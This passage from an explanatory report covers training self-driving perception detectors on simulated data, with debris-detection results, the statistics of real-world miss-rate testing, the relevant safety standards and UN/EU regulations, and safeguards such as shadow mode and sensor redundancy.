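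The labels are exact, even for a distant object that an annotator might overlook. In fact, Choe and colleagues' detector found some debris that human annotators had missed. Simulated streets also contain no real faces or number plates, so a developer can store and share the images without exposing anyone's movements. (This advantage is weaker if the scenes are reconstructions of real streets, or if an image generator trained on real recordings produces the images.)

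None of these benefits requires a developer to give up real training data, however. Simulated hazards can also supplement real recordings of ordinary traffic.

### Training on synthetic debris

Choe and colleagues trained their detector on this kind of mixture. They added objects rendered from 20 3D models, such as tyres, pallets and mufflers, to about 5,000 real road images without debris. Their program chose renders that matched the weather and time of day in each photograph, and placed them on the road in or near the vehicle's path. It rejected physically impossible positions, such as a pallet in the sky.

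The detector therefore learned debris from simulation but roads from real images (level 7 on the scale of real-data use). After each round of training, the researchers used its errors on real debris to design new synthetic images, which also puts the result at level 3. If they used the final test images for this, as their description suggests, it probably raised the score.

The real data came from driving towards 30 kinds of debris placed on private roads. None of these objects matched the synthetic ones. The table shows mAP on about 3,000 real images at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Small debris is 8 to 25 pixels tall, and large debris is over 100 pixels tall.

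| Training images | Small | Medium | Large | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 with synthetic debris | 35.1 | 41.4 | 6.2 | 35.4 |
| 10,000 with real debris | 73.9 | 83.8 | 75.3 | 76.4 |
| Both | 74.8 | 91.8 | 80.4 | 80.5 |

The detector trained on synthetic debris scored 97.8 on new images made the same way, but only 35.4 on real debris. A developer who tested it only on synthetic debris would have thought the problem was almost solved. The score on real debris is too low to support the abstract's claim that the detector detects it accurately.

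The detector was weakest on large objects, which are often the closest ones. Choe and colleagues explain that they concentrated on distant debris and included few images of close objects. The overall score of 35.4 does not reflect this weakness. They report giving large objects a weight of 5, medium ones 1 and small ones 0.5, but these weights would produce an overall score of about 14.

At the chosen confidence setting, more than 99% of the detector's reports of real debris were correct, so a passenger who saw only its warnings would think it very reliable. However, it found less of the debris than the other two detectors did.

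With a lower confidence threshold, the model would find more debris but also raise more false alarms. Choe and colleagues consider false alarms especially dangerous, because sudden braking on a motorway can cause a collision with the car behind.

The real-trained detector's training images came from only a few places, and if the test images came from the same places, its score of 76.4 is probably inflated. On synthetic debris in varied real surroundings, it scored just 4.2. Combining real and synthetic training images gave the best result on real debris, which supports using simulation to supplement real data on rare hazards rather than replace it.

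### How many real encounters a safety claim needs

If a detector misses a share p of pedestrians, the probability that it detects all of n independently chosen pedestrians is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if the detector finds all n pedestrians, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 3/n.

To support a claim that the detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 real encounters without a miss. If the detector misses any pedestrians, they need more encounters.

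| Claimed upper limit on the miss rate | Encounters with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

A detector's true miss rate must be well below the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. A detector that misses 1 in 20,000 has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

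Even an accuracy of 99.99%, or one miss in 10,000, can be too low for a large fleet. Robotaxi fleets in China and the US reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. If each vehicle had to react to 50 pedestrians a day, the fleets would miss 40 pedestrians a day at that rate. Most would not be hit, since they might move away or another sensor might detect them.

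Video frames of the same person in the same surroundings are not independent, so they do not count as separate trials toward the 30,000. If a team films 1,500 pedestrians for 20 frames each and the detector finds every pedestrian in every frame, counting each pedestrian once gives an upper bound on the miss rate of 3/1,500, or 1 in 500. Counting every frame would wrongly lower that bound to 1 in 10,000.

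This dependence also affects how dangerous a given miss rate is. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 10% of frames. If the misses were independent, it would miss someone in ten successive frames only once in 10 billion times, and the vehicle could safely ignore a single missed frame. But if it misses one pedestrian in ten for the whole approach because it can't distinguish dark coats from the road, the vehicle won't brake in time for those people. A safety test should therefore treat each approach to a pedestrian as one encounter, and count it as a miss if the detector doesn't find the person in time for the vehicle to stop.

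Testing a model takes the same number of real encounters whether it was trained on real or simulated data. Training in simulation can reduce the labeling needed for training, but not the number of real encounters needed for testing. Marcus and colleagues closed most of their LiDAR sim-to-real gap by fine-tuning on about 400 real scans. A team that has to collect tens of thousands of real encounters for testing saves little data collection by leaving out a few hundred training scans.

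Test labels can at least be simpler than training labels. For each encounter, the reviewer only has to judge whether the system detected the pedestrian in time, not draw an exact box in every frame. But if the team changes the model after each miss and retests it on the same encounters, the model gradually adapts to those particular pedestrians, and the 3/n bound no longer holds.

For rare hazards, collecting enough real test data may be impractical. If a vehicle met dangerous debris once every 10,000 kilometres, collecting 30,000 encounters would take 300 million kilometres of driving. A test track could stage 300 different encounters, but these could at best show a miss rate below about 1 in 100, and only for the kinds of debris and conditions tested. Simulation is therefore most useful for hazards whose real miss rate is hardest to prove.

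### What standards and regulations require

Several guidance documents apply to the safety evidence for a simulation-trained perception system. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise from the limits of a vehicle's intended functions, including perception errors, even when nothing is broken. Developers following it should look for unknown hazardous scenarios as well as test known ones. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies safety engineering to AI in road vehicles, including separate requirements and checks for datasets. Under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, developers should write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, but the standard sets no minimum detection score.

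In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to show that their data are complete and representative of the intended operating conditions, and to keep test data separate from training data.

None of the four bans training only on simulated data. A team that trains this way still has to show that the data represent the real operating conditions, which is difficult without real recordings for comparison.

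The EU regulation on fully automated vehicles is more specific about tests. Approval may draw on simulation, track tests and drives on real roads, but it may not rest solely on simulation. The approval authority has to carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, where they are relevant to the vehicle's operational design domain (the conditions in which it is meant to work). These include:

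- a stationary pedestrian, and one crossing the lane at 5 kilometres per hour
- a cyclist crossing the lane at 15 kilometres per hour
- a car turning right across the path of a cyclist
- an obstacle that the vehicle can't drive over, such as a dustbin or a fallen bicycle
- a harmless object such as a manhole lid, for which the vehicle must not brake hard

Dummies and mobile platforms may replace real road users if they have the right characteristics for the vehicle's sensors. The tests check the finished vehicle, whatever data its perception model was trained on.

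These tests could expose a detector that has failed to transfer, but they can't show that its miss rate is low. The collision-avoidance list contains seven pedestrian and cyclist scenarios. If an authority ran each one ten times without a miss, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate would be about 3/70, or 4%, and it would apply only to dummies on a test track. The manufacturer has to show in a separate assessment that the vehicle remains safe in untested conditions.

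Under the regulation's overall standard, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This standard does not directly limit how often a detector may miss objects, because a missed object causes a crash only in some circumstances.

Simulated evidence has to pass a credibility assessment of the simulator's capability, accuracy (how well it reproduces the target data), correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. The result defines the conditions in which a manufacturer may use the simulator as evidence. United Nations rules for driver-assistance systems, in which a human remains responsible, have an annex with similar requirements.

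This assessment applies only to simulators used for validation, so a manufacturer could train a detector in a crude simulator and prove its safety by other means. The five properties don't include independence from the training simulator, though a careful assessor could raise the problem of a blind spot shared by the training and validation simulators under accuracy or fitness for purpose.

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved rules with a wider reach, which *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. There are two versions, one under a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise one another's approvals and one under a separate international agreement. The 1958 version, draft Regulation No. 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within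 six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026), so it was not yet in force in late 2026.

The other version is a global technical regulation under the 1998 agreement, which includes the US and China. It has no direct effect on manufacturers in those countries. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country has to go through its own process to bring the rules into national law.

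The technical regulation requires virtual, track and real-world testing, a safety case and monitoring after deployment, according to a summary in the vehicle regulation register GlobalAutoRegs (*ADS*, 2026). These requirements cover how safety is proven and don't forbid training only in simulation. GlobalAutoRegs also lists an amendment proposed in June 2026 that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

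The UN rules don't set a maximum miss rate. According to a co-chair of the working group that drafted them, they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The law firm Sidley makes the same point about performance metrics in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This flexibility makes sense because vehicles differ in their sensors and operating conditions, but it means the manufacturer has to propose a limit and the assessor has to judge whether it is strict enough.

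Some of the guidance is unfinished. A UN working group plans to submit a reference document on AI in June 2027. Virtual tests are also under discussion as an optional alternative to physical ones in vehicle regulations, and GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved issues. If virtual tests replace physical ones, the independence of the test simulator will matter much more.

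### Safeguards before and after release

The most direct safeguard is a real test set that the team never uses for training or for choosing a model. The team needs separate results for each important class and condition, such as pedestrians at night or cyclists in rain. To show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 for four classes in five conditions, it needs about 3,000 encounters for each of the 20 combinations, or 60,000 in total. In practice, a team would have to concentrate on the most dangerous combinations.

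A team can collect many of these encounters by running the new model on vehicles that another system or a human drives. This is often called shadow mode. The new model receives live sensor data but doesn't control anything. The software saves the moments when the new model's detections differ from the existing system's, so reviewers have to check only a small part of the recordings.

Shadow mode can't reveal objects that both systems miss. If the new model misses 1% of pedestrians and the existing system misses half of those, comparing the two will give the new model a miss rate of 0.5%. Reviewers also need to check a random sample of the cases where the systems agree. Shadow mode doesn't show how the vehicle would behave under the new model's control either.

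A monitor for unfamiliar input can run alongside the detector after release. One common design measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the training images, and raises an alarm above a set distance. If the training images were simulated, almost every real image may exceed that distance. To avoid constant alarms, the developer has to set the threshold using real recordings, which don't need labels. The threshold may then accept ordinary real scenes in which the detector performs badly. A monitor that judges whole images can also miss a small unfamiliar object in a familiar street.

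False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. At ten images per second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per image means an alarm every 100 seconds on average. A vehicle that stopped at every alarm would be unusable, and the EU approval tests check that a vehicle doesn't block traffic with too many emergency stops.

Adding an independent sensor can reduce misses more directly. If a camera system and a radar system each miss 1 obstacle in 100, and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle only 1 time in 10,000. But if some condition makes both fail in 1 encounter out of 1,000, the combined miss rate is at least ten times higher. Two detectors trained in the same simulator may share such a weakness even if they use different sensors, since neither was trained on objects the simulator leaves out. A simple rule that brakes for any solid obstacle in the LiDAR data doesn't depend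 on training examples, though it may brake for harmless objects and won't help with obstacles that reflect the laser weakly.

Staged release limits the harm from errors that testing has missed. A developer can start at low speed, in a small area and with a safety driver, then remove these limits as evidence accumulates. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, a vehicle needs about 2 metres to stop from 10 kilometres per hour and 26 metres from 50. A detector that recognises pedestrians only within 10 metres could therefore be safe at the lower speed but not the higher. Results from one stage are weak evidence for the next if the new area has different road users, weather or lighting.

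Developers can also increase the number of vehicles in stages. This matters for automated parking in Europe, where a March 2026 amendment removed limits on how many vehicles manufacturers could have approved, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). A larger fleet encounters rare failures sooner, but it may also repeat the same failure in many places before the developer can correct it.

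After release, the developer needs a way to find objects the detector missed, because a log of its output won't contain a pedestrian it didn't detect. The vehicle has to save raw sensor data around hard braking, interventions and disagreements between sensors, and the developer should also review a random sample of uneventful driving. If this reveals a missed class of objects, the developer can add it to the simulator and retrain, but the retrained model needs a new test on real encounters.
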